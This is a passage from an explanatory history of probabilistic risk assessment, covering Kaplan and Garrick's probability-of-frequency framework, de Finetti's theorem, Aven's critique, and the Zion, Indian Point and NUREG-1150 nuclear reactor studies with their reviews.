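If the copies were identical down to the last crack and gust of wind, the weld would presumably break in all of them or in none, so the frequency would be 1 or 0. Harry Martz, a statistician at Los Alamos National Laboratory, discussed this case in *Is Probability of Frequency Too Narrow?* (1993). He recalled that Kaplan and his colleagues had compared a one-time event to tossing a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which.

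### Kaplan's three formats

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the text of a talk he gave in 1996, Kaplan listed three "formats" for stating how likely a scenario is.

A frequency describes a situation that repeats. A probability describes a "one shot" situation such as a mission to Mars, where the analyst can state only a degree of confidence that the mission will succeed. A probability of frequency applies when the situation repeats, or the analyst can imagine it repeating, but nobody has yet done the experiment.

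Kaplan illustrated frequency, probability and probability of frequency with laboratory animals. Researchers who give a group of animals a dose of a chemical can report the fraction that got sick, which is a frequency. Before dosing one particular animal, they can state only a probability that it will get sick. If they imagine dosing the whole population, some fraction would get sick, and they can put a probability distribution over that fraction. If they then test 100 animals and none gets sick, the distribution narrows at the high end. If one animal in ten were susceptible, the probability of this result would be about 0.00003. This result cannot distinguish a fraction of one in 10,000 from one in a million, because 100 healthy animals are almost certain in either case.

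Kaplan considered the third format, probability of frequency, the most general and by far the most useful. The two-faced coin supports the claim of generality, since a one-shot event can be treated as a frequency that is either 0 or 1. For such an event, however, giving the frequency a probability adds nothing. Saying that the mission succeeds with probability 0.7 is the same as saying that its frequency of success is 1 with probability 0.7.

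The third format is useful only where the imagined repetitions are believable. Martz pointed out that one person may be willing to imagine a series of identical trials that another finds inconceivable, so the choice of format is sometimes subjective.

In another example, Martz asked 56 Los Alamos employees for the probability of a crewed mission to Mars before 2050. The average was 0.49, and four-fifths of the answers lay between 0.01 and 0.92, with a cluster at exactly 0.5 and a hump on either side. A plot of these answers shows only how much the staff disagreed, although it looks much like a plot of an analyst's uncertainty about a frequency. Martz called the distribution of answers a frequency of probability.

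### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a way to justify the two layers without assuming that a frequency exists. Kaplan and Garrick listed one of his books as further reading but did not use this result.

De Finetti started from a judgment about observable yes-or-no events, such as whether a plant has a turbine trip in each month. An analyst who judges a series of these events exchangeable thinks that the order of the results makes no difference to their joint probability. A trip followed by two quiet months is as probable as two quiet months followed by a trip. The analyst need not treat the months as independent, and may well think that a trip this month makes one next month more likely.

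De Finetti proved that if an infinite series is exchangeable, the probability of any particular run of n results that includes k events is

P(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ) = ∫ φᵏ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(φ) dφ, with φ running from 0 to 1,

for some probability distribution p(φ). If only a few values of φ are possible, the integral becomes a weighted sum. The series behaves as if somebody had drawn a value of φ from p(φ) once, kept it secret, and then let each trial produce an event with that chance. In an endless series the fraction of events would settle at φ, so p(φ) expresses the analyst's uncertainty about that fraction. Someone who thinks that probabilities are only degrees of belief can therefore still use Kaplan and Garrick's two layers.

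Suppose the frequency φ is either 0.1 or 0.5 and the analyst thinks the two equally likely. The probability of an event on the next trial is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. The probability of events on both of the next two trials is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.13. If the first trial produces an event, the probability of an event on the second is 0.13 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.43. It is higher than 0.30 because the first event raises the probability that φ is 0.5 from 0.5 to about 0.83.

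Here are three analysts who all give the next event a probability of 0.30.

| Belief about φ | Next trial | After one event | After one trial without an event | Events on both of the next two trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ is 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| φ is 0.1 or 0.5, equally likely | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| φ is 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first analyst learns nothing from experience, while the third, who has the two-faced coin, learns the frequency exactly from one trial, even though both start with the same average. In general, after one event, the probability of another is the mean of p(φ) plus its variance divided by its mean. In the middle row the variance is 0.04, and 0.30 + 0.04 ÷ 0.30 is again 0.43.

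This correction can be large for rare accidents. In the invented facility with three accident scenarios, the 100-death accident had a frequency of 0.00001 a year with probability 0.9 or 0.001 a year with probability 0.1, for a mean of 0.000109. One such accident would raise the mean to about 0.00092, more than eight times its previous value. An analyst who had kept only the mean would have no basis for calculating this change.

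### Short series, aging plants and unlike plants

The theorem requires a series that could go on forever. It fails for two draws from an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball, if the first ball isn't put back. Red then black and black then red each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable. But two reds are impossible, and the theorem's formula gives the probability of two reds as the average of φ², which can be zero only if φ is certainly zero. In that case the first ball could never be red, yet it is red half the time.

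This limit rarely matters if the short series could be the start of a much longer one. With 500 balls of each color, the probability of drawing two reds is 0.24975, and the formula with φ = 0.5 gives 0.25.

Change over time is a more serious problem. A pump that failed five times in its first year and never in the next four is probably past its early faults. One that ran well for four years and then failed five times is probably wearing out. Both failed five times in five years, so an analyst who treats the years as exchangeable must make the same forecast for both. Repairs are also a problem, because an accident often leads engineers to fix what caused it, but under the theorem an event can never make the next one less probable. Such changes are a bigger problem for AI systems, because developers may change them every few months.

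Differences between plants came up in January 1983, at a hearing on the two Indian Point reactors north of New York City. A report for the NRC had estimated the frequency of severe core damage from the record of American reactors as a whole. In 432 reactor-years there had been one such accident, at Three Mile Island, and the report used event trees to count the near misses as equivalent to about one more. Two in 432 is about 4.6 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, nearly 100 times the core-melt frequency in WASH-1400.

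Kaplan, who had worked on the Indian Point risk study, answered the report in *Licensees' Testimony of Stanley Kaplan on Board Question 1.2* (1983). He noted that a review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had found the estimated contribution of the near misses to be about 30 times too high. He added that reactors across the non-communist world had by then had one accident in about 1,500 reactor-years of operation.

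Kaplan objected mainly to treating all reactors alike. Risk studies of different plants had found core-melt frequencies from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ per reactor-year, a factor of 50, and a single plant's frequency could change when its owner modified the plant, as had happened during the Indian Point study. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators, and then a relief valve stuck open. Kaplan testified that the steam generators at Indian Point hold more water, so the relief valve there would not open even if the backup supply were delayed by 20 to 30 minutes.

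Kaplan was testifying for the plants' owners, but his point about differences in design is valid regardless. The record still counted against WASH-1400's estimate, because one accident in 1,500 reactor-years is about 13 times the study's frequency. If every reactor had the WASH-1400 frequency, the probability of at least one accident in 1,500 reactor-years would be about 7 percent, which is low but not low enough to show that the estimate was wrong. As Kaplan noted, the two figures also concern different events, because WASH-1400 estimated the frequency of core melts and the fuel at Three Mile Island had suffered severe damage.

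The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis later made the same point in terms of exchangeability. He noted in a set of slides that dividing the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years assumes that all the reactors are nominally identical and operate under the same regulatory system. He illustrated the danger of this assumption with the comedian George Burns's joke that anyone who lives to 100 should rejoice, because very few people die past that age.

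Kaplan and Garrick had already described a remedy in 1981, in which the analyst uses the records of many plants to estimate the distribution of the frequency across plants, then takes that distribution as the prior for the plant in question. The analyst needs only to judge the plants exchangeable before seeing their records, and no longer has to treat a year at one plant as equivalent to a year at another.

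Emergency diesel generators are a good example because they start often enough to have a useful failure record. Suppose the generators at half of all stations fail once in 100 demands, and those at the other half fail three times in 100. At one station, they have failed twice in 117 demands, a record Martz used for illustration. Bayes' theorem gives the station a 46 percent probability of being in the worse half, and a mean failure frequency of 0.019. This mean lies between the station's observed frequency, 0.017, and the average for all stations, 0.020.

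Martz noticed that the second layer in such a case can be a frequency rather than a degree of belief. If there were many stations with two failures in 117 demands, about 46 percent of them would be of the worse kind, and someone could in principle count them. He called this share a frequency of frequency. It probably gives the firmest meaning to an uncertain frequency, but nobody can obtain it for core melts at a plant that few others closely resemble.

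### The objection that some events have no frequency

The first dispute arose within months, when Lee Abramson, a statistician who later worked with Martz on the diesel generators, criticized Kaplan and Garrick's paper. Kaplan and Garrick replied in the same volume of *Risk Analysis* with *Some Misconceptions About Misconceptions* (1981). By 1988, according to Martz, C. A. Clarotti and the decision analyst Ronald Howard had argued that the frequencies of rare accidents in reactor studies are fictional parameters, which nobody should interpret as the result of repeated trials.

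Terje Aven (2010), a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, developed the objection further. Aven uses "chance" for a frequency in de Finetti's sense, and holds that an analyst who introduces a chance must justify it by describing a population of similar situations, so that the chance is the fraction of them in which the event occurs. This is easy for a thumbtack that is tossed repeatedly, but a unique situation may have no such population. The analyst is then uncertain about whether the event will occur, but has no unknown frequency to be uncertain about.

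Aven tested the idea on a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, with homes less than a kilometer away and a ferry terminal a few hundred meters away. In his simplified event tree, people outside the plant die only if gas leaks, does not ignite at once, and ignites later. He first gave each step a single probability, by comparison with drawing a ball from an urn: 0.005 for a leak, 0.3 for immediate ignition, and 0.2 for delayed ignition. The probability of at least one death is then 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.0007.

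Aven then repeated the analysis with uniform probability distributions for three unknowns: the frequency of a leak (0.003 to 0.007), the chance of immediate ignition (0.2 to 0.4), and the chance of delayed ignition (0.1 to 0.3). A simulation of 1,000 draws gave a 44 percent probability that the frequency of a fatal accident was between 0.0004 and 0.0007, and almost no probability that it was above 0.0016. The mean of this distribution is still 0.0007 because he assumed the unknowns were independent.

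The usual reason for adding the second layer is that it lets the analyst learn from new data by Bayes' theorem, as de Finetti's formula shows. Aven recommended the simpler analysis for the gas plant because the authorities had to decide once, at a particular time, and no new data were expected. He accepted that chances could be decisive for a plant already in operation, where results keep arriving.

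This seems right for a single decision that nobody will revisit, but it leaves out two uses of the second layer. The second layer helps in deciding whether to pay for a further study first, because that depends on how much the estimate might change. It also matters when the same unknown affects many trials. If a company planned 50 gas plants of the same design, a wrong guess about ignition would be wrong for all of them, and the probability of several fatal accidents would be higher than if it were calculated from the average frequency alone, as in the last column of the table of three analysts.

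### Aven's definition of risk

Aven also proposed defining risk as the combination of events A, their consequences C, and the uncertainty U about whether the events will occur and what the consequences will be. This definition leaves out probability, which enters only when an analyst describes the risk. The full description is (A, C, U, P, K), where P stands for the probabilities and K for the background knowledge behind them. Under this definition, Kaplan and Garrick's triplets are one way to describe a risk.

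He took probability out of the definition because a probability can hide how little the analyst knows. An analyst in the 1970s might have given a diver in the offshore oil industry a 1 percent probability of health problems over the next 30 years, since there was no strong sign of danger. Many divers later became seriously ill. Kaplan and Garrick might have answered that an analyst who knew so little about the effects of diving should not have been so confident. The example seems to be an argument against overconfident analysts at least as much as against probability.

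The real safety studies of the gas plant are a better example. The analysts assumed that if a passing ship struck a tanker at the quay, sparks from the collision would ignite the gas at once, so they never considered a cloud of gas drifting toward the public. Jan Erik Vinnem, a Norwegian safety researcher whom Aven cites, could find no explanation of how sparks would ignite such cold, heavy gas. He also reported that the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths rose by a factor of 56 between the first assessment and an update that included the engineering details. The main report never used the word "uncertainty". A family of risk curves would have helped only if the analysts had treated the assumption of immediate ignition as uncertain.

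### Replies, and where the dispute stands

Kaplan's general reply was that the two sides had misunderstood each other for two centuries. Statisticians rejected "subjective" probability because they took it to mean personal opinion. Kaplan preferred to call it "evidence-based", since he held that the evidence alone determines it. This answers the charge that probability is arbitrary, but it does not show that a frequency exists for a given plant. Kaplan and Aven would have agreed that one probability is enough for the Mars mission. They differed over the many cases in between, such as accidents at particular plants. Kaplan was willing to imagine repeating these, but Aven wanted a justification first.

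Apostolakis treated frequencies as part of what he called the "model of the world", meaning the event trees, fault trees and other assumptions an analyst uses to represent the plant. On this view a frequency is a parameter of a model, and the analyst has to defend the model as a useful description. He also cautioned that risk assessments "do not 'predict' the future" but assess possibilities to inform decision makers.

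In 1996, Ali Mosleh and Vicki Bier suggested another reading, which does not need frequencies. Suppose an analyst would put the yearly probability of a fatal accident at the gas plant at 0.0002 if a collision would ignite the gas at once, and at 0.002 if it would not. If the analyst does not know which is true, they can report both numbers with a probability for each. The spread then shows how much learning the answer would change the assessment.

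Aven objected that analysts cannot be uncertain about their own probabilities, because those probabilities have no true value to be wrong about. On this view, an analyst who thinks the two cases equally likely should report only the average, 0.0011. The average is the right probability for an immediate decision. But even if Aven is right, reporting the two numbers as well shows the owner that the ignition question is worth investigating.

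Martz doubted that analysts could always separate chance variation from lack of knowledge, and he thought that when they could not, the only reasonable course might be to treat all uncertainty as degree of belief. Few later writers have gone that far. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) considered long-run frequency probability perfectly suited to chance variation and subjective probability suited to lack of knowledge, a distinction close to Kaplan and Garrick's.

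The definition of risk has moved further from the 1981 paper. The Society for Risk Analysis, whose first committee gave up on defining the word, published a glossary in 2015 that lists several definitions, including one close to Aven's, and allows analysts to describe uncertainty by means other than probability. In *Three influential risk foundation papers from the 80s and 90s*, Aven (2020) acknowledged the 1981 paper's importance but used the society's recent documents to question how far it still represents the state of the art.

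The vocabulary is still unsettled. Kaplan tried again to make usage consistent in *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties* (1993), a note prompted by other researchers' work on what happens after a core melts. In a conference talk after Kaplan's death, Garrick returned to his friend's old complaint that the subject of probability was a "Tower of Babel".

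## The Zion and Indian Point studies, 1981 to 1984

Garrick's consulting firm, Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, gave probability distributions to frequencies at real reactors despite doubts about whether a single plant has a frequency. The firm studied Zion, near Chicago, and Indian Point, north of New York City, where Westinghouse and Fauske and Associates were its partners. The plants' owners commissioned the studies, and the NRC hired reviewers to look for errors.

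### Why the owners commissioned the studies

In September 1979, six months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, asked the NRC to suspend the licenses of Indian Point Units 2 and 3. Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's office of reactor regulation, replied in February 1980 with orders for better training and drills at Indian Point and Zion. More people lived near these two sites than near any other American nuclear plant. According to a staff list of 111 sites that used 1970 population figures, 218,000 people lived within ten miles of Indian Point and 190,000 within ten miles of Zion, compared with a median of about 24,000.

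Denton recalled these events in a meeting transcribed as NRC's *Discussion of Indian Point Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1984). Nobody had studied either plant in detail, so the staff did not know whether the two plants accounted for a disproportionate share of the national risk. Denton ordered the owners to study ways of limiting the harm from an accident, and they chose to do a full risk assessment, which he had not asked for.

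More than 50 specialists worked on the Indian Point study for about two years, beginning in January 1980. The study's 12 volumes reached the NRC in March 1982, according to *Response To Specific Questions On The Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress. By then the Commission had ordered a special hearing on Indian Point and announced that it would base its decision primarily on how extreme the plant's risks were compared with those of other operating plants.

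### Linking the plant, the containment and the site

The analysts built three models and ran them in order. The plant model combined event trees and fault trees, as WASH-1400 had, and produced hundreds of thousands of scenarios. They picked out those in which the core melted and sorted them into 21 groups, called plant damage states, by how the core melted and whether the containment's sprays and fan coolers still worked.

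The containment model continued from each damage state. Its 12 event trees had more than 12,000 end points, which the analysts sorted into 13 categories of radioactive release. The site model then estimated where the wind would carry a release and how many people it would harm, given the weather, the population and the evacuation. The analysts ran it for only six categories, because early calculations showed that the others were too rare or too mild to matter much.

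The frequency of a release category comes from adding up all the ways to reach it:

rⱼ = Σ dᵢ × cᵢⱼ, summed over the damage states i,

where dᵢ is the frequency of damage state i and cᵢⱼ is the chance that it ends in release category j.

The NRC staff linked its own models of Indian Point in the same way. It estimated that a fire at Unit 2 would melt the core and also disable the containment's cooling with a frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Without cooling, steam and gas would have a 0.4 chance of bursting the containment, about 13 hours after the accident began. The frequency of that outcome is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.4 = 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Using its site model, the staff estimated that such a release would cause no early deaths, because people would have time to leave, but an average of about 3,770 later deaths from cancer.

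In most of the cases that make up the other 0.6, the molten fuel would sink through the concrete floor after three days or more, and little radioactive material would reach the public. Indian Point's floor contains basalt, which gives off much less gas under molten fuel than the more common limestone concrete. Frank Rowsome, the staff's main witness, told the commissioners that a plant with a limestone floor could not contain such an accident. The containment needed its own model because two plants with the same frequency of core melt can have very different risk curves.

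The staff used a single number at each step, whereas Garrick's team used probability distributions and combined them by the method in Kaplan and Garrick's appendix to produce a family of curves.

### How the analysts chose the distributions

Berry, Brisbin and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories, examined these distributions closely in *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study* (1984). Sandia reviewed both studies for the NRC.

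The Zion analysts started with a distribution based on published data and updated it by Bayes' theorem with Zion's own record. For a diesel generator's failure to start, the starting distribution had a mean of 3 percent and a wide spread. Zion's generators had failed to start 30 times in 1,693 attempts, or 1.77 percent of the time, and the updated distribution had a mean of 1.82 percent and a standard deviation of about a third of a percentage point. With so many attempts on record, almost any reasonable starting distribution would have given about the same answer.

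The safety injection pumps, which push water into the reactor after a leak, had run for only 46 hours, without a failure. The generic rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and the updated mean was 1.55 × 10⁻⁵. A pump that failed on average once in 1,000 hours would run 46 hours without failing about 95 percent of the time, so the record hardly constrained the estimate, which came almost entirely from the analysts' starting assumption.

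For many components, the analysts took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles in WASH-1400 and treated it as the range between the 20th and 80th. They did this to express more uncertainty than the earlier study had, which answered the Lewis committee's main complaint. The wider ranges also raised the estimates, because a wider log-normal distribution has a higher mean. The mean doubles if the ends of the original range differ by a factor of 10, and rises about 16 times if they differ by a factor of 100.

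Berry and colleagues noticed that the analysts had made exceptions without saying so. The analysts had not widened the ranges for pipe ruptures, reactor vessel ruptures, or leaks through the valves that separate the reactor's high-pressure water from low-pressure pipes outside the containment. All three estimates would have been substantially higher under the general rule. The reviewers did not think every exception had produced a wrong answer, and their own model of the main valve accident gave the same frequency as the study, about 10⁻⁷ a year. Reviewers at Argonne National Laboratory objected that the analysts had widened the ranges for human error less than those for equipment, although people knew less about human error.

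The reviewers also questioned the analysts' interpretation of the starting distributions. The Zion analysts had described them as the "known results of experiments on populations", which implied that someone had measured how failure rates vary from plant to plant. Berry and colleagues called this claim "presumptuous", because the plant data in WASH-1400 amounted to one year of incident reports. They thought it more plausible to treat the distributions as the analysts' personal beliefs. In that case, the analysts should have carefully questioned themselves and the plant's staff instead of applying a formula to published numbers.

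The terminology also caused problems. The Zion analysts used "frequency" both for failures per year and for failures per attempt, and one page of the study gave a "probability" of 4.11, which is possible for a rate but not for a probability.

The reviewers' deepest doubt was whether one team's beliefs, however carefully updated, were worth much to people who did not share them. Kaplan and Garrick held that rational people with the same evidence must assess the risk identically, and the Zion review was a fair test of this in practice. Comments on the draft review from Commonwealth Edison, which owned the plant, and its consultants led Sandia to correct several errors. This narrowed the disagreement, but substantial differences remained.

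### The Indian Point results

The analysts drew a probability distribution for the frequency of core melt at each Indian Point reactor. GAO listed the main results beside the estimates the NRC staff later gave at the hearing.

| Core melts per reactor-year | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Study, median | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Study, mean | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Study, 90 percent bound | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
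| NRC staff, single estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,500 |

The analysts were 90 percent confident that core melts at Unit 2 would occur no more often than once in 1,000 reactor-years. At Unit 3 the mean core melt frequency was twice the median, because the distribution had a long tail of high frequencies.

Fires, earthquakes and high winds accounted for 82 percent of the core melt frequency at Unit 2. At Unit 3, leaks of cooling water accounted for 61 percent and fires for 33 percent. The difference came partly from Unit 2's control building, which had light walls and stood in a corner between other structures. In an earthquake, the buildings could sway and collide, which might bring down the control room ceiling.

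The analysts drew risk curves for deaths and injuries at the 10, 50 and 90 percent levels. GAO reported these points from the 50 and 90 percent curves for Unit 2.

| Harm from an accident at Unit 2 | 50 percent curve, per reactor-year | 90 percent curve, per reactor-year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more early deaths | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 10 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 4.8 million | 21 |
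| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 29 million | 34 |
| 1 or more later cancer deaths | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 100 or more later cancer deaths | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 4 |
| 1,000 or more later cancer deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 4 |

The curves for early deaths spread apart as the number of deaths grows, an improvement on WASH-1400's Executive Summary, which had applied the same error factors along the whole curve. The curves for later cancers lie much higher and closer together. The median frequency of at least one cancer death is nearly as high as the median frequency of core melt, while early deaths are thousands of times rarer because they require the containment to fail quickly or the release to bypass it.

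### How GAO read the curves

GAO wrote its report for Representative Richard Ottinger, who chaired a House subcommittee on energy. The report called the 10, 50 and 90 percent labels "confidence levels". Kaplan and Garrick meant these labels as probabilities, but in classical statistics a 90 percent upper confidence bound comes from a procedure that, over many repeated sets of data, gives a bound at or above the true value about 90 percent of the time. A reader who knew only the classical meaning could easily have thought that the curves were based on data alone, without a starting distribution.

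GAO also used "best estimate" loosely, to mean the median in its table of deaths and injuries and the mean in its comparison with the NRC staff's estimates. A footnote gave a third meaning, a single value that leads to conservative results. The choice between mean and median mattered most for Unit 3, where the staff's estimate was three and a half times the study's mean but seven times its median.

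The worst confusion was in the cover letter, which Ottinger was more likely to read than the appendixes. GAO wrote that the study "predicted with 90 percent confidence" that the likelihood of an accident causing any early death was one in 1.7 million years. The analysts had actually said that it was probably lower, with an even chance that it was below one in 17 million years and only one chance in ten that it was above one in 1.7 million. The letter also gave the likelihood of any harm to public health as one in 1,000 years, without mentioning that this too was the 90 percent bound.

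GAO correctly explained the 90 percent bound in an appendix. Its main conclusion was that the analysts had found the leading causes of risk but not the "precise level of risk". This was accurate, but the analysts had published a range and had not claimed to know a precise level.

### The missing accident at Zion

Sandia judged the Zion study "comprehensive and competent" but found a serious omission. Zion's component cooling water system cools other equipment, including the pumps that inject water into the reactor. The analysts had assumed that these pumps could run without the cooling water, in which case losing it would melt the core only if the pumps also failed for an unrelated reason.

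Commonwealth Edison later reported that the pumps would fail soon after losing their cooling, and Berry and colleagues worked out what would follow. The two charging pumps, which cool the shaft seals of the main reactor pumps, fail within about ten minutes. The seals overheat and fail about half an hour later, and the four main pumps together leak up to 1,200 gallons a minute. The falling pressure starts the safety injection pumps, which also fail within about five minutes. Unless somebody restores their cooling within about 45 minutes, the core melts.

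Sandia put the frequency of this scenario at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, about 12 times the frequency of the most frequent scenario in the study. It made up more than half the total frequency of the 14 leading core melt scenarios on Sandia's revised list, nine of which had not been on the study's list. Nobody had recorded a complete loss of component cooling water at Zion or the other plants in the data, so Sandia's estimate rested on very little evidence.

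The scenario also depended on the seals, which both the study and the review assumed would always leak badly when uncooled. Sandia calculated that the frequency of core melt would fall about tenfold if they did not. The 14 scenarios add up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ if the seals leak and to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ if they do not. Kaplan and Garrick's definition allows both values, but because both teams assumed the leak, the published distributions looked narrower.

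The review also found that Zion had no procedure for testing the equipment that cooled the pump rooms. Sandia assumed that the plant would start testing, as promised, but calculated that without tests the frequency of core melt could be up to 50 times higher, under pessimistic assumptions about the operators.

### What the reviewers found at Indian Point

Sandia found a related omission at Indian Point, where the analysts had not considered a pipe break in the component cooling water system. Sandia concluded that such a break was the leading cause of core melt at Unit 3. The study's allowance for unlisted scenarios was too small to cover this omission.

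The analysts had also modeled the reactors with five planned modifications, but the owners then postponed one that would have helped in accidents where the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. Without it, the frequency of core melt from such accidents was about 17 times higher than the study had estimated for Unit 2 and 23 times higher for Unit 3.

Sandia's largest disagreement with the study's estimates was over hurricanes. Its reviewers thought that the analysts had made "questionable assumptions" about the winds, and put the frequency of core melt from hurricanes at Unit 2 about 20 times higher. Other NRC reviewers called the difference "modest in an absolute sense", because the uncertainty was so large. Sandia would not calculate uncertainty ranges for fires, earthquakes and storms, citing too little data and immature methods. Yet these causes made up four-fifths of the core melt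 frequency at Unit 2, so the study's ranges were least reliable for the causes that contributed most.

The analysts had not allowed for an earthquake's effect on evacuation in the site model, though an earthquake strong enough to wreck the plant would also wreck the roads. Reviewers could not check how much this omission mattered because the model was a proprietary computer program. The NRC staff tried an extreme case in its own model, with everyone outdoors and unable to leave for 24 hours, and early deaths rose by less than a factor of two.

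### Why the staff would not calculate its uncertainty

The NRC staff combined Sandia's corrected frequencies with its own models of the containment and the site. Its estimate of core melt frequency for Unit 2 equaled the study's 90 percent bound. Its estimate for Unit 3 exceeded the bound, so the study's own distribution gave less than a one in ten chance that core melts there were as frequent as the staff estimated.

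The staff said the difference was not significant, because the analysts had understated their uncertainty and a proper range would have included both estimates. They may well be right, since almost every reviewer thought the ranges were too narrow. But a wide enough range would include any two estimates, and the staff never said how wide it should be. One consultant to the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety suggested that the study's risk estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

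The staff did not formally calculate the uncertainty in its own estimates. It testified that the uncertainty from many sources, such as approximations in the models and missing scenarios, "cannot be mathematically derived". Kaplan and Garrick would probably have agreed, but replied that the analyst should state a degree of confidence anyway. The staff's position avoided false precision, but it left the commissioners with single numbers and no indication of how much to trust them.

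### The meeting of September 5, 1984

The hearing on Indian Point lasted 55 days and included about 221 witnesses. The licensing board that ran it sent its recommendations to the Commission in October 1983. Eleven months later the five commissioners met with the staff to learn how the risk assessment worked and about what Chairman Nunzio Palladino called "the uncertainty in the results". According to the transcript, Rowsome mentioned that the owners had used probability distributions for uncertain data, but no commissioner asked about the 10, 50 and 90 percent curves.

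The commissioners asked many questions about what the risk estimates left out. Palladino and Lando Zech asked about sabotage, and Rowsome answered that no risk assessment had ever modeled it. James Asselstine asked about operators. At Three Mile Island they had misunderstood the accident, and in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama they had saved the reactor by improvising. The models left out both kinds of behavior. "How much uncertainty can you assign to that?" Asselstine asked. Rowsome said it mattered less for the most harmful accidents, because so much had already failed in them, but he did not give a number.

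Frederick Bernthal suggested calculating the worst an operator could do. Rowsome replied that the staff could work out what would happen if an operator turned off every safety system, but not how likely that was. In terms of the risk triplet, the staff had a scenario and its consequence but no frequency.

One exchange was about steam explosions. If molten fuel drops into water all at once, the steam could hurl a piece of the reactor vessel through the containment. WASH-1400 had put the chance of this at about 1 in 100 per core melt, and the staff now put it at 1 in 10,000. But according to a new Sandia report, the chance could be anywhere between zero and one. Denton said that the staff's consultants and the head of the Sandia program still favored 1 in 10,000, and that experts would meet in October to discuss it.

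The range from zero to one made a large difference to the estimated deaths. The staff put the core melt frequency at Unit 2 at about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year even after repairs, and calculated that a steam explosion that broke the containment would kill about 1,300 people soon afterward. If a core melt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such an explosion, these explosions add less than 0.0001 early deaths a year. If a melt is certain to cause one, they add about 0.45, which is 30 times the staff's total for all accidents. Hardly anyone believed the higher figure, but even a 1 in 100 probability that it was right would have added 0.0045 deaths a year, nearly a third of the total.

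Rowsome gave the commissioners an argument that did not depend on the models. Reactors like these had run for well over 1,000 reactor-years with one damaged core and no full meltdown, so the average frequency of core melts could hardly be much above 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Even if every melt killed 1,000 people, the average would be one death per reactor-year. Rowsome would start to seriously consider a shutdown at ten to 100 deaths a year. The argument is robust because it needs few assumptions, but it measures risk as the product of frequency and harm, which Kaplan and Garrick had found misleading.

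The staff was more confident that the plant met a safety goal when its risk estimate was far below that goal. It estimated that the plant added 11 millionths to the risk of cancer death that people living within 50 miles faced from all other causes. The Commission's proposed goal allowed 1,000 millionths, and Rowsome thought errors in the assessment were very unlikely to be large enough to make up the difference. For early deaths within about a mile of the plant, the estimate was a quarter to a third of the goal, and Rowsome said the staff did not know "with a high level of confidence" whether the plant met it.

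The staff wrote in its slides that its estimate of total risk and its comparison with other plants both failed its own test for reliable use, because too many uncertain features affected them. But the Commission had chosen comparison with other plants as the primary basis for its decision. At the time of the hearing, Zion was the only other plant with a comparable study of fires, earthquakes and storms. The staff concluded that Indian Point's risk to society was within the range for other plants, but could not say whether it was average or above average.

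The staff did trust the list of scenarios. Four weaknesses had accounted for about 90 percent of the risk as first estimated, and ordinary engineering analysis could confirm that each was real. The owners put a bumper between Unit 2's control building and the neighboring building, added alternative power cables at both reactors in case of fire, and agreed to shut Unit 2 down when a hurricane threatened. They could make that last change without settling whether Sandia's hurricane estimate was right. The staff estimated that the repairs cost on the order of a million dollars, averted harm worth about a quarter of a billion dollars, and reduced the frequency of severe releases tenfold. Rowsome said the repairs had covered the cost of the whole inquiry, including the hearings, about ten times over.

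Zech drew a similar lesson, saying that working through the trees had to make plants safer, whatever the commissioners thought of the final numbers. The meeting ended without a decision, and the commissioners agreed to ask the other parties to comment on the transcript. In 1985 the Commission allowed both reactors to keep running.

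## Uncertainty bands in the NRC's five-plant study of 1990

In 1984 the NRC staff gave the commissioners single numbers for Indian Point and said that much of the uncertainty in them could not be calculated. In 1990 the agency published uncertainty bands for five plants in *Severe Accident Risks*, known by its document number, NUREG-1150. The plants were Surry in Virginia, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Zion in Illinois. Rasmussen's team had already analyzed Surry and Peach Bottom for WASH-1400. Sandia National Laboratories did most of the work on the 1990 study.

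### How 200 runs gave 200 risk curves

As in the Zion study, the analysts linked models of the plant, the containment and the surrounding area. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Gorham, Breeding and colleagues, 1993) explains that the team built simple, fast models so that a computer could run the whole chain hundreds of times. Each run used different values for the uncertain inputs, such as the frequency of a power failure, the pressure that would burst the containment, and the share of radioactive iodine that would escape from melting fuel. The team did 150 runs for Zion, 250 for Grand Gulf and 200 for each of the other plants.

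Each uncertain input had a probability distribution. For a plant with 200 runs, the computer used Latin hypercube sampling, dividing each distribution into 200 slices of equal probability and drawing one value from each slice. With 200 ordinary random draws, there is a 37 percent chance that none comes from the top half-percent of a given distribution. Latin hypercube sampling always includes one such value, but it cannot guarantee that high values of two inputs occur in the same run.

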